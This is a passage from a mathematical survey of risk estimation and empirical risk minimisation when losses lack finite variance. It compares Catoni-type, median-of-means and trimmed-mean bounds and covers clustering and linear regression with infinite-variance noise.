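Squaring this inequality turns the right-hand side into a $p$-th power. The difference between the truncated losses $\frac1\alpha\phi(\alpha(f-\mu))$ and $\frac1\alpha\phi(\alpha(f'-\mu))$ therefore has variance at most $C^2\alpha^{p-2}d_p(f,f')^p$, where $d_p(f,f')=(\mathbb E|f(X)-f'(X)|^p)^{1/p}$. This bound is finite whenever the losses have finite $p$-th moments, but the factor $\alpha^{p-2}$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

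The matching measure of class size raises the diameters to the power $p/2$:

$$\gamma_{\beta,p}(\mathcal F,d)=\inf\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/\beta}\big(\operatorname{diam}A_j(f)\big)^{p/2}.$$

Let $S$ be the largest slope of $\phi$. For large enough $n$, their Theorem 3 states that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the excess risk is at most

$$6S\Big(2^{p+1}C_p\alpha^{p-1}v_p+\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n\alpha}\Big)+C\log\frac2\delta\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^{p-2}}n}\,\gamma_{2,p}(\mathcal F,d_p)+\frac{\alpha^{(p-2)/2}}n\,\gamma_{1,p}(\mathcal F,D)\Big).$$

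They assume a bound on $\mathbb E|f(X)|^p$ instead of the central moment, which changes $v_p$ by a factor of at most 2. With $\alpha$ of order $(\log(1/\delta)/(nv_p))^{1/p}$, both main terms shrink like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, the same rate as for a single mean. The user must know $p$ to construct $\phi$, and $p$ and $v_p$ to set $\alpha$.

A remark after the theorem leaves out the factor $\log(2/\delta)$ in front of the class term. As printed, the class term would shrink as the required confidence rises. With the factor restored, it grows like $(\log(2/\delta))^{(3p-2)/(2p)}$, where the exponent is 0.83 at $p=1.5$.

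Theorem 3 also requires a finite supremum distance, so the faster ERM bound covers every problem that Theorem 3 covers. For constant predictions in $[0,1]$ under absolute loss, with $p=1.5$, $v_p=1$ and a failure probability of 5%, the ERM bound falls below 1 at 12 observations. The first term of the bound in Theorem 3 does so only at about 39,000, even with the best $\alpha$ and the smallest possible slope, $S=1$.

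Theorem 4 of the same paper replaces the supremum distance with the empirical distance $\big(\frac1n\sum_i|f(X_i)-f'(X_i)|^p\big)^{1/p}$, so it also covers losses whose differences are unbounded. As in the second theorem of 2015, its class term contains an upper bound on the functional $\gamma_{2,p}$ of the sample that holds with probability at least $1-\delta/8$. The rate in $n$ is again $n^{-(p-1)/p}$.

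The paper's supplement, *Supplementary to “Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance”*, applies this to squared loss with bounded predictions. If $\mathbb E|Y|^{2p}$ is finite and no prediction exceeds $\Delta$, the class term contains the factor

$$\Big(\Delta^p+\mathbb E|Y|^p+\sqrt{8v_p/(n\delta)}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The supplement has the exponent $1/p$, but the proof gives $\frac12$, and the units of the bound require it. The last term inside the bracket comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the average of the $|Y_i|^p$.

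Share returns satisfy this moment condition for every $p$ below 1.5, which gives a rate close to $n^{-1/3}$. But with squared loss and bounded predictions, ERM already reaches $n^{-1/2}$ if $\mathbb EY^2$ is finite, and so does the median of means once $Y^2$ is subtracted from the loss. Theorem 4 is useful when the loss differences have infinite variance, for example under absolute loss with linear predictors and very heavy-tailed inputs.

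The modified functional also restricts the class more. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$, the integral that bounds $\gamma_{2,p}$ is finite only for $a<p$, whereas Dudley's integral is finite for $a<2$. Functions of three variables with bounded second derivatives have $a=1.5$, so the integral bounding $\gamma_{2,p}$ is finite for them at $p=2$ but not at $p=1.5$.

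Chen and colleagues also extended Zhang and Zhou's simpler objective, an average of truncated absolute losses, to $p$ below 2 by making the same change to $\phi$. Their error bound tends to zero as the sample grows, but this method also requires the value of $p$.

### Blocks and trimmed values

The median of means needs no new machinery. The proof of its uniform bound uses a variance only once, in Chebyshev's inequality for a single block, and the inequality of von Bahr and Esseen can take its place. A block average strays from the risk by more than $r/2$ with probability at most $2v_p/(m^{p-1}(r/2)^p)$, and the proof needs this to be at most $\frac18$. The smoothing, bounded-difference and symmetrisation steps remain as they were. With probability at least $1-e^{-K/8}$,

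$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat\mu_f-R(f)|\le\max\Big(64\,\mathcal R_n,\ 2(16v_p)^{1/p}\Big(\frac Kn\Big)^{(p-1)/p}\Big).$$

$K$ depends only on $\delta$, as it does for a single mean. For $p=1.5$, $v_p=1$ and 24 blocks, the second term is 1.7 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.37 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

Theorem 3.1 of Oliveira and Resende gives a bound of the same form for the trimmed mean. Let $E_n$ be the expected uniform deviation of the plain average, which the theorem assumes to be finite. On clean data the user discards $k=\lceil\log(2/\delta)\rceil$ values at each end, four of them at a failure probability of 5%, whatever the sample size. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

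$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat\mu_f-R(f)|\le384\Big(8E_n+\inf_{1\le q\le2}v_q^{1/q}\Big(\frac{\log(3/\delta)}n\Big)^{1-1/q}\Big).$$

If an adversary replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the data, with $\eta\le\frac14$, the constant doubles, $k$ increases by about $1.5\,\eta n$, and the bracket has the additional term $\inf_{q\ge1}v_q^{1/q}\eta^{1-1/q}$. The choice of $k$ does not depend on $p$, as in the case of a single mean.

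The proof depends on a statement that Oliveira and Resende call the counting lemma. For a level $M$, count the observations at which $|f(X_i)-R(f)|>M$, and let $V_M$ be the largest such count over the class. Let $\tau_M$ clip a number to the interval $[-M,M]$. If

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb P\Big(|f(X)-R(f)|>\frac M2\Big)+\frac8M\,\mathcal R_n\{\tau_M(f-R(f)):f\in\mathcal F\}\le\frac t{8n},$$

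then $V_M\le t$ with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. In other words, a single level $M$ works for all functions at once, and each of them exceeds it on at most $t$ observations.

To prove the lemma, Oliveira and Resende smooth the count between $M/2$ and $M$, as in the median-of-means proof. Bousquet's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for the largest of many sums, bounds the fluctuation of the largest smoothed count. Since the smoothed indicator has slope $2/M$ and is constant above $M$, the contraction principle bounds the expected largest smoothed count in terms of the Rademacher complexity of the clipped functions.

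If the user trims $k \ge t+\eta n$ values at each end, the remaining values lie within $M$ of the risk for every function. Trimming the original values then gives the same mean as trimming the clipped ones, and this trimmed mean differs from the average of all the clipped values by at most $6kM/n$. The clipped values are bounded, so Bousquet's inequality applies again to their average.

The $p$-th moment determines how large $M$ has to be. By Markov's inequality, $M$ of order $v_p^{1/p}(n/t)^{1/p}$ makes the probability in the lemma small enough. Clean data allow $k=t$, and three errors then remain:

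- the effect of trimming, $tM/n$;
- the bias from clipping, at most $v_p/M^{p-1}$;
- the random fluctuation of the clipped average, about $\sqrt{M^{2-p}v_p\,t/n}$.

All three are of order $v_p^{1/p}(t/n)^{(p-1)/p}$. The lemma also requires $M$ to be at least of order $n\mathcal R_n/t$, so the trimming error $tM/n$ is at least of the order of the Rademacher complexity, which gives the class term in the theorem.

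For $p=1.5$, $v_p=1$ and a failure probability of 5%, the confidence term falls below 1 at about 230 million observations for the trimmed mean and at 49,000 for the median of means. The trimmed mean is better in its dependence on $\eta$.

### A class term that is too large

Without a variance, the class term of both bounds can be very large. Suppose that each of 1,000 predictors has an independent loss, equal to 46,416 with probability one in ten million and 0 otherwise. Then $v_p$ is 1 at $p=1.5$. In a sample of 10,000, at least one predictor has a large loss with probability 0.63. One large loss raises its predictor's average by 4.6, so $E_n$ is about 2.9, and the trimmed-mean theorem multiplies it by 3,072. By a union bound, a median of means with 80 blocks puts all 1,000 estimates within 0.8 of the true risks with probability 95%.

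The trimmed mean can match this if the user trims more. Oliveira and Resende derive their theorem from a more general one, which contains only the Rademacher complexity of the clipped functions and requires neither a finite $E_n$ nor any moment above the first. For $N$ clipped functions, Bernstein's inequality bounds that complexity, and the lemma's condition holds once $t$ is at least of order $\log N$. Trimming about $\log(N/\delta)$ values at each end then gives an error of order

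$$v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(N/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for $N$ independent losses. Let the $j$-th loss equal $s_j c$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, where the sign $s_j = \pm 1$ is unknown. If $(1-q)^n=1/N$, about one of the $N$ losses is zero on the whole sample. The data give no information about the sign of its mean, so any estimate is wrong by at least $cq$ with constant probability. Since $q$ is about $\log N/n$, this error has the same order as the bound above when $\delta$ is constant.

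### Two ghost samples

Høgsgaard and Paudice prove a bound for the ordinary median of means over infinite classes, with a logarithmic class term. They approximate the class by a finite set of functions, which may depend on the data, and the approximation may fail on a few blocks.

Their condition involves three independent samples, each with $K$ blocks of $m$ observations. With high probability, there must be a set of at most $N(\varepsilon,m)$ functions such that every $f$ in the class has a neighbour $\pi(f)$ in the set. The average of $|f-\pi(f)|$ over a block must be at most $\varepsilon$ on all three samples, except at no more than $2K/625$ of the $K$ block positions (0.32%). A class satisfies the condition if it has a finite cover in mean absolute distance whose size does not depend on the distribution. Classes of functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and finite fat-shattering dimension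 at every scale have such covers.

Suppose the condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ once $K\ge K_0(\delta)$. Theorem 1 states that the median of means is within $\varepsilon$ of the risk for all functions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$m\ge\Big(\frac{400\cdot16^p\,v_p}{\varepsilon^p}\Big)^{1/(p-1)},\qquad K\ge\max\Big\{K_0\Big(\frac\delta8\Big),\ \frac{10^6\ln2}{99},\ 50\ln\frac{8N(\varepsilon/16,m)}\delta\Big\}.$$

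If we ignore $K_0$ and constants, the sample size is $(v_p/\varepsilon^p)^{1/(p-1)}\log(N/\delta)$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the union bound for $N$ functions.

**Symmetrisation.** The median of means misses $R(f)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ only if at least half of the block averages do. The lower limit on $m$ ensures that a block average misses by more than $\varepsilon/16$ with probability at most $1/200$. So on a second, imaginary sample, a ghost sample, almost all of the block averages for the same $f$ are accurate. A third sample replaces the unknown $R(f)$: on most blocks its averages are within $\varepsilon/16$ of the risk, and one can compare the other two samples with them. Up to a factor of 4 in probability, a failure requires some $f$ for which

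- at least 48.01% of the blocks in the first sample differ from the third by more than $15\varepsilon/16$, and
- more than 97.01% of the blocks in the second sample lie within $2\varepsilon/16$ of the third.

Replacing $f$ by its approximation $\pi(f)$ in the finite set changes the block averages by at most $\varepsilon/16$ on all but 0.32% of the blocks. For some function in the finite set, the block averages must therefore differ from those on the third sample by more than $12\varepsilon/16$ on at least 47.69% of the blocks in the first sample and on fewer than 3.31% in the second.

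**Permutation.** The first two samples have the same distribution, so we can swap their $i$-th blocks with probability $1/2$, independently for each $i$. For a fixed function, an imbalance between 47.69% and 3.31% then has probability at most $e^{-K/50}$. A union bound over the $N$ functions completes the proof.

The theorem's constants are very large. For $p=2$, variance 1 and accuracy 0.1, it requires blocks of $400\cdot256/0.01=10{,}240{,}000$ observations. The second lower limit on $K$ is 7,002, so the total is about 72 billion observations. The earlier uniform bound for the median of means needs about 102,000 observations for the same accuracy with the constant predictions under absolute loss, at a failure probability of 5%. However, the class may be very large, because the term with $N$ exceeds 7,002 only when the finite set has more than $10^{58}$ members.

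The 7,002 blocks are unnecessary. With that many, a Chernoff bound guarantees with probability at least one half that at most 1.495% of the ghost blocks are inaccurate. The expected share is at most 0.5%, so Markov's inequality guarantees the same with probability at least 66% for any number of blocks. Hoeffding's inequality also improves the bound in the permutation step from $e^{-K/50}$ to about $e^{-K/10}$. With both changes, about 50 blocks are enough for a single function at a failure probability of 5%, but the blocks are so long that the total is still about 500 million observations.

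The table compares the four bounds at $p=1.5$, with $v_p=1$ and a failure probability of 5%. The last column shows when the part of each bound that remains for a single function falls below 1. This part bounds the excess risk for the Catoni-type estimate and the uniform deviation for the others.

| Method | Class enters through | User must know | Below 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni-type estimate, Fang and colleagues | $\gamma_{2,p}$ and $\gamma_{1,p}$ | $p$, $v_p$, $\delta$ | 39,000 or more |
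| Median of means, bounded differences | Rademacher complexity | $\delta$ | 49,000 |
| Trimmed mean, Oliveira and Resende | $E_n$ | $\delta$, $\eta$ | 230 million |
| Median of means, Høgsgaard and Paudice | size of a finite approximation | that size, $\delta$ | 4.6 trillion |

### Clustering with centres anywhere

Høgsgaard and Paudice apply their theorem to k-means with squared distance and no limit on where the centres lie. Let $Q$ be a set of $k$ centres in $\mathbb R^h$, $R(Q)$ its expected squared distance and $\sigma^2=\mathbb E\|X-\mathbb EX\|^2$. They divide the loss of $Q$ by $\frac12(\sigma^2+R(Q))$, so that distant centres do not produce unbounded losses. If $\hat\mu_Q$ is the median of means of the original loss, their result says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

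$$|\hat\mu_Q-R(Q)|\le\frac\varepsilon2\big(\sigma^2+R(Q)\big)$$

once the sample size is at least of order

$$\frac{v_p^{1/(p-1)}}{\varepsilon^{p/(p-1)}}\Big(hk\log k\,\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The constant $v_p$ bounds the central $p$-th moment of the normalised losses and is finite if $\|X\|$ has a finite $2p$-th moment. Since the best $k$ centres have risk at most $\sigma^2$, minimising $\hat\mu_Q$ over all sets of centres gives an excess risk of at most $4\varepsilon\sigma^2$ for $\varepsilon<1$.

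The 2017 result for plain averages requires a fourth moment, and its sample size has a factor of $1/\delta$ multiplying $hk\log k$. The new bound has an additive $\log(1/\delta)$ term instead and also covers data with between two and four moments. It is consistent with the example in which $X$ equals $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$, because $v_p$ then grows like $n^{p-1}$ and the theorem requires more than $n$ observations.

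The condition on $K_0$ makes the stated constants even larger here, because it requires $2\cdot8000^2\ln(8e/\delta)$ blocks, or about 780 million at a failure probability of 5%. With $v_p=1$ at $p=2$ and accuracy 0.1, this means $8\cdot10^{15}$ observations. In the proof, a block is good if its points are not too far from the mean on average, and a block is bad with probability at most 1 in 8,000. For the finite set, about 0.31% of the blocks can be bad, which is 25 times the expected share. A Chernoff bound that uses this gap needs only about 730 blocks.

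### Regression without bounded inputs

The regression theorem covers linear predictors whose coefficient vector has norm at most $W$, and any continuous, nonnegative loss $\ell(\langle w,Z\rangle-Y)$ with a uniformly bounded $p$-th moment. As stated, it assumes that $(Z,Y)$ has a product distribution, so the response is independent of the inputs and the inputs would be useless for predicting it.

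The proof does not use this independence. A block is good if the average of $\|Z\|_1+|Y|$ over its three samples is at most 1,250 times its expectation, which fails with probability at most $1/1250$ by Markov's inequality. For every observation in a good block, $\|Z\|_1+|Y|$ is then at most $3750\,m$ times its expectation. This confines all residuals to a bounded interval, on which the loss is uniformly continuous, so a sufficiently fine grid of coefficient vectors approximates every loss on the good blocks. The observations must be independent, but $Z$ and $Y$ may depend on each other in any way within an observation, so the theorem holds for real regression problems.

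For a loss with slope at most $\lambda$ and $\ell(0)=0$, and for $W\ge1$, the sample size is of order

$$\varepsilon^{-p/(p-1)}\Big(h\log\frac{W\lambda}\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

if $\langle w,Z\rangle$ and $Y$ have bounded $p$-th moments. The 2015 theorem and Theorem 3 of Fang and colleagues both require bounded inputs for this problem. Squared loss is continuous as well, but its $p$-th moment requires $2p$ moments of the residuals.

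Høgsgaard and Paudice point out that the Rademacher complexity of this class had no explicit bound that they knew of. For losses of bounded slope, a short calculation gives one. The contraction principle removes the loss and the response, and since $p\le2$,

$$\mathcal R_n\le\frac{\lambda W}n\,\mathbb E\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|Z_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\frac{\lambda W}n\,\mathbb E\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|Z_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\lambda W\big(\mathbb E\|Z\|^p\big)^{1/p}\,n^{-(p-1)/p}.$$

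Together with the bounded-difference bound, this gives the same rate without the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the result depends on the number of coefficients only through $\mathbb E\|Z\|^p$. With $h$ independent heavy-tailed inputs, this moment can be of order $h$, and the required sample size then grows like $h^{1/(p-1)}$, or $h^2$ at $p=1.5$. In the bound of Høgsgaard and Paudice, the required sample size grows only linearly in $h$. Their bound is better when there are many heavy-tailed inputs, and the Rademacher bound is better when $\|Z\|$ is moderate and $h$ is large.

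### Open questions for general classes

**Matching bounds.** Høgsgaard and Paudice leave open the problem of finding matching upper and lower bounds for uniform estimation. The lower bound for $N$ independent losses settles the finite case only when the losses are unrelated. Similar functions have similar risks, so a union bound over a fine cover counts nearly the same estimation error many times. If the cover has $N$ functions and $\log N$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, Høgsgaard and Paudice's sample size gives an error of order $n^{-2/7}$ at $p=1.5$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for one mean. The sharp result by Alon, Hanneke and colleagues covers only bounded functions.

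**The right measure of class size.** When the differences between losses have no variance, the mean-square distance is infinite and the Gaussian width does not exist. The method of Bartl and Mendelson, which estimates the links of a chain separately, suggests a substitute. With only a $p$-th moment, a median of means estimates a link at stage $s$ to within a constant times $(2^s/n)^{(p-1)/p}$ times its $L_p$ norm. Adding up the links as before gives a uniform error of order

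$$n^{-(p-1)/p}\Big(\gamma_{p/(p-1)}(\mathcal F,d_p)+\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E|f(X)|^p\big)^{1/p}\big(\log(1/\delta)\big)^{(p-1)/p}\Big),$$

where the functional $\gamma_\beta$ now has $\beta=p/(p-1)$. At $p=2$ this is the bound with the Gaussian width. For a finite class it is the union bound, and it remains finite if $\log N$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$ with $a<p/(p-1)$, which allows any $a$ below 3 at $p=1.5$. But the user must know all the $L_p$ distances up to a constant factor. It is also unclear whether this functional is necessary, since the Gaussian argument for the width has no direct counterpart here.

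When $p$ is unknown, the median of means and the trimmed mean still adapt to it in their confidence terms without tuning, but the user cannot calculate the resulting error without $p$ and $v_p$. The Catoni-type estimate needs both numbers in advance, and the chain of links needs the distances for the right $p$. For underestimates of the risk of non-negative losses, the one-sided bound by Eshima and colleagues applies to plain averages, which do not involve $p$. No such bound holds for overestimates. Eshima and colleagues cite a Student's $t$ example by Lei and colleagues (2026) showing that finite moments alone cannot guarantee exponentially small probabilities.

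**Rates faster than the one-mean rate.** A uniform deviation cannot shrink faster than the error for one mean, but an excess risk can. Suppose a version of Bernstein's condition holds,

$$\mathbb E|f(X)-f^*(X)|^p\le D\,\big(R(f)-R(f^*)\big)^\theta,\qquad0\le\theta\le1,$$

for some constant $D$. Comparing $N$ predictors in pairs, with a median of means for each difference, then gives an excess risk of order

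$$\Big(\frac{\log(N/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/(p-\theta)}.$$

For $p=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.046 at $\theta=0$ (the rate for estimating one mean) and 0.0001 at $\theta=1$. Squared loss with independent noise that has only $p$ moments corresponds to $\theta=p/2$, which gives 0.002. Infinite classes would require combining this condition with a class term that counts only the functions near $f^*$ and measures their distances in $L_p$. The theorems of Fang and colleagues and of Høgsgaard and Paudice do not do this, because they measure the whole class and include the error of estimating a single risk.

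## Linear regression with noise of infinite variance

For linear regression with squared loss, the upper and lower bounds on the error agree up to constants even when the noise has no variance. The model is

$$Y=\langle w^*,Z\rangle+\xi,\qquad \mathbb E[\xi\mid Z]=0,\qquad \mathbb E\big[|\xi|^p\mid Z\big]\le v_p,$$

with $h$ unknown coefficients and $1<p<2$. The noise may otherwise depend on the inputs, so one type of policy can produce rare, enormous claims while another produces none.

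If the noise has infinite variance, every predictor's risk is infinite. The difference between the squared losses of $w$ and $w^*$ still has a finite mean, which we can take as the excess risk. This mean is $\|w-w^*\|^2$, where $\|w\|=(\mathbb E\langle w,Z\rangle^2)^{1/2}$. The bounds below are for the error $\|w-w^*\|$.

### Which noise is hard

Infinite noise variance alone does not worsen the convergence rate of linear regression. If the noise is symmetric, the conditional mean of the response is also its conditional median, which can be estimated without finite variance. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) obtains the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for symmetric noise, even Cauchy noise, which has no mean. *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) uses absolute loss to recover low-rank matrices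 when the noise has a finite moment of order only slightly above one, with squared error proportional to the number of free parameters divided by $n$.

Skewed noise can also be handled if it is independent of the inputs. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and we truncate the noise at a fixed level, replacing $\xi$ by $\psi(\xi)$. Then $\mathbb E[\psi(\xi)Z]=\mathbb E\,\psi(\xi)\,\mathbb EZ=0$, so truncation does not bias the coefficients. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, assume noise independent of the inputs. With heavy-tailed inputs, they reach the usual finite-variance rate by filtering out observations with outlying inputs and applying Huber's loss to the rest.

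Noise is difficult to handle when its skew depends on the inputs. If only commercial policies produce enormous claims, truncating claims lowers the estimated cost of those policies and leaves the others unchanged. Absolute loss has the same problem because it estimates the median, and Zhang and Zhou's truncated version also needs noise with finite variance.

### How much to truncate

Suppose we could see the noise and set to zero the fraction $\gamma$ of values with the largest magnitude, those above some level $\tau$. This biases the regression. In any direction $u$ with $\|u\|=1$, Hölder's inequality bounds the bias by

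$$\mathbb E\big[|\langle u,Z\rangle\,\xi|\,\mathbf 1\{|\xi|>\tau\}\big]\le v_p^{1/p}\,\gamma^{(p-1)/p}.$$

In return, the remaining noise has a finite variance. Below $\tau$ we have $\xi^2\le\tau^{2-p}|\xi|^p$, and by Markov's inequality $\tau\le(v_p/\gamma)^{1/p}$, so the variance is at most $v_p^{2/p}\gamma^{-(2-p)/p}$. Regression with finite-variance noise has an error of order the standard deviation times $\sqrt{h/n}$, which here is

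$$v_p^{1/p}\,\gamma^{-(2-p)/(2p)}\sqrt{\frac hn}.$$

The two errors are equal at $\gamma=h/n$, where each is $v_p^{1/p}(h/n)^{(p-1)/p}$.

A simpler method estimates one coefficient at a time. If the covariance of the inputs is known, we can rescale them to be uncorrelated with mean square 1. Each coefficient is then a mean, $w^*_j=\mathbb E[Z_jY]$, which the median of means can estimate. Combining the $h$ errors gives, up to a logarithm of $h$,

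$$\sqrt h\;v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The factor $\sqrt h$ is too large because each estimate truncates at $\gamma$ near $1/n$, as if there were only one coefficient, which leaves too much variance once $h$ fluctuations add up. With $\gamma=h/n$, the error grows only like $h^{(p-1)/p}$, which is $h^{1/3}$ at $p=1.5$.

Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance*, had found the same improvement for estimating a mean vector in $h$ dimensions. Their polynomial-time method discards observations far from a rough first estimate, with a cutoff distance that depends on $p$, then takes a kind of median of block averages. They also proved a matching lower bound.

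### Huber regression with a growing threshold

A fixed threshold in Huber's loss leaves a permanent bias for skewed noise, so Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, let the threshold grow with the sample:

$$\tau=v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac n{h+\log(2/\delta)}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $(h+\log(2/\delta))/n$ of the noise values exceed this level on average. If the inputs have tails as thin as a Gaussian's and $n$ is at least a constant times $h+\log(2/\delta)$, the error is at most of order

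$$v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{h+\log(2/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The user needs $p$ and $v_p$ to set $\tau$. Sun and colleagues suggest cross-validation, and they analyse a version of Lepski's method for noise with finite variance. The inputs need thin tails because Huber's loss limits only the residual. An observation's effect on the fit is its truncated residual multiplied by its input, so an observation with a very large input can still have a very large effect.

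For fixed, bounded inputs, their upper and lower bounds both contain the factor $\sqrt h$. But the lower bound is also multiplied by $a$, the smallest absolute value among the entries of $\frac1n\sum_iu_iZ_i$ for some choice of signs $u_i$. The length of this vector is at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_iZ_iZ_i^\top$, which they assume to be bounded, so $a$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt h$ and cancels the factor. The lower bound therefore does not grow with the dimension, and the thin-tailed case shows that an upper bound need not contain $\sqrt h$ either.

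### Pruning with a threshold taken from the data

In *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) reach the same rate with heavy-tailed inputs and without knowing $p$ or $v_p$. Their method converts any regression routine for finite-variance noise into one for infinite variance, provided the routine's error on $N$ observations with noise variance at most $\sigma^2$ is guaranteed to be at most $\sigma r_N$ with the required confidence. For a good routine, such as the pairwise methods, $r_N^2$ is of order $(h+\log(1/\delta))/N$.

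1. On a quarter of the data, fit the coefficients by least absolute deviations, which minimises the average absolute residual. Do this separately on many blocks and keep the fit $\hat w$ with the smallest median loss over a second set of blocks.
2. On a fresh block of $N$ observations, compute the absolute residuals of $\hat w$. Set the threshold so that a fraction $64\gamma$ of them exceed it, where $\gamma=r_N^2+\log(1/\delta)/N$.
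3. On another fresh block, replace every residual above the threshold by zero.
4. Run the finite-variance routine on the inputs and the pruned residuals. Its output estimates $w^*-\hat w$, so add it to $\hat w$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on new data, about $\log_2n$ times with small blocks and once more with two large blocks that together hold half of the sample.

The first step needs only a finite mean, but it estimates the conditional median, which can differ from the mean by as much as $v_p^{1/p}$. The later steps remove this error by returning to squared loss.

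The best fraction to prune is about $(h+\log(1/\delta))/n$, which depends on neither $p$ nor $v_p$, so the threshold can be chosen without knowing them. Sun and colleagues compute the corresponding threshold from $p$ and $v_p$, whereas an empirical quantile gives it directly. The same idea lets the trimmed mean adapt to unknown moments, and Tajdini and colleagues use it to remove $p$ from the pruning step of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues.

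Repetition is necessary because the residuals contain the current error as well as the noise. Let

$$\kappa=\sup_{\|w\|=1}\mathbb E\langle w,Z\rangle^4,$$

which is 3 for Gaussian inputs. One round turns a fit with error $e$ into a fit with error at most

$$32\,\big(v_p^{1/p}+\sqrt\kappa\,e\big)\,\gamma^{(p-1)/p}.$$

If $\gamma$ is small enough, each early round shrinks the part due to $e$ at least eightfold. After these rounds $e$ is below $v_p^{1/p}/\sqrt\kappa$, and the last round reduces the error to order $v_p^{1/p}\gamma^{(p-1)/p}$. Using a fresh block in each round keeps the pruned observations independent of one another given the threshold and the current fit, which the routine's guarantee requires.

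### The rate, and an example

With a good routine and a large enough sample, the final fit satisfies

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|\le C\,v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{h+\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ depends only on $p$ and the routine. The confidence term adds to the dimension instead of multiplying it.

With $p=1.5$, $v_p=1$, $h=10$, $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and all constants dropped, the method prunes about 15 observations. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of at most 3.0, which the routine multiplies by 0.038, giving an error of 0.11. Estimating one coefficient at a time gives an error of 0.24 and needs about ten times as much data to reach 0.11.

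For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the squared error is about $h/n$ times the average squared noise. Since $\sum_i\xi_i^2\le(\sum_i|\xi_i|^p)^{2/p}$, Markov's inequality bounds the error by $\sqrt h\,(v_p/\delta)^{1/p}\,n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which is 3.2 in the example.

| Method | Inputs | Error | User must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Gaussian | 3.2 | nothing |
| One coefficient at a time | known covariance | 0.24 | $\delta$, covariance |
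| Huber regression | thin-tailed | 0.11 | $\delta$, $p$, $v_p$ |
| Pruning | finite fourth moments | 0.11 | $\delta$, $r_N$ |

The guarantee for pruning requires $n$ to be at least of order $\kappa^2h\log(1/\delta)$ and, up to logarithms, at least of order $\kappa^{p/(2(p-1))}(h+\log(1/\delta))$. Rare features make $\kappa$ large. If one coefficient belongs to a type of policy that 1% of customers hold, $\kappa$ is at least 100, and the first condition alone requires 460,000 observations in the example, ignoring constant factors.

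The theorem's constants are too large for it to give a usable numerical guarantee. At $\delta=0.01$, Step 1 splits its quarter of the data into $2\times2{,}358$ blocks, which is more blocks than its 2,500 observations. With Gaussian inputs and $r_N^2=(h+\log(1/\delta))/N$, the theorem's conditions hold only from about $10^{41}$ observations. The proof uses the constant $2^{40}$ in both conditions, but 1,450 would be enough in the second, which lowers the figure to about $10^{14}$.

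### Why no method can do better

Tajdini and colleagues prove the lower bound with a problem in which every observation involves only one coefficient. The response is zero except with probability $h/(4n)$, when it is $4n/h$ times its conditional mean. Each coefficient appears in about $n/h$ observations, so with probability at least $3/4$ all its responses are zero and the data do not reveal its sign. For $n\ge h$, any method then errs by at least

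$$\frac18\,v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac hn\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1/6$ for some choice of signs.

In this problem $\kappa$ equals $h$, far above its value for Gaussian inputs. Tajdini and colleagues remark that their upper bound matches once $n$ is of order $h^3$, up to logarithms. This follows from their conditions only for $p\ge4/3$; at $p=1.2$ the conditions require $n$ of order $h^4$.

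A similar argument suggests that the dimension term is also necessary for Gaussian inputs, at least if the moment bound only has to hold on average over the inputs. Suppose the response is $\langle w^*,Z\rangle/q$ with probability $q=h/(4n)$ and zero otherwise. About $h/4$ responses are non-zero, and each gives one linear equation for the $h$ coefficients. These equations leave about three quarters of the directions undetermined, so the error is of order $\|w^*\|$. The moment bound allows $\|w^*\|$ to be of order $v_p^{1/p}(h/n)^{(p-1)/p}$.

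The confidence term comes from the special case of estimating one mean. If the first input is a random sign, $Z_1=\pm1$, and the other coefficients are zero, then $Z_1Y=w^*_1+Z_1\xi$, so the lower bound for one mean applies to $w^*_1$. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) proves that bound with the constant $2^{-1/p}$ and with $\log(1/(2\delta))$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$. In the example the bound is 0.046, so no method can guarantee a smaller error.

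### Computation and arbitrary inputs

Least absolute deviations is a convex problem and the thresholds are quantiles, so the method's running time depends on the inner routine. A polynomial-time routine from 2020 by Cherapanamjeri, Hopkins and colleagues requires a stronger condition on the inputs than finite fourth moments. A 2024 procedure by El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu requires only fourth moments, but has no efficient algorithm. The user must also supply $r_N$, including its constant, to choose the fraction to prune.

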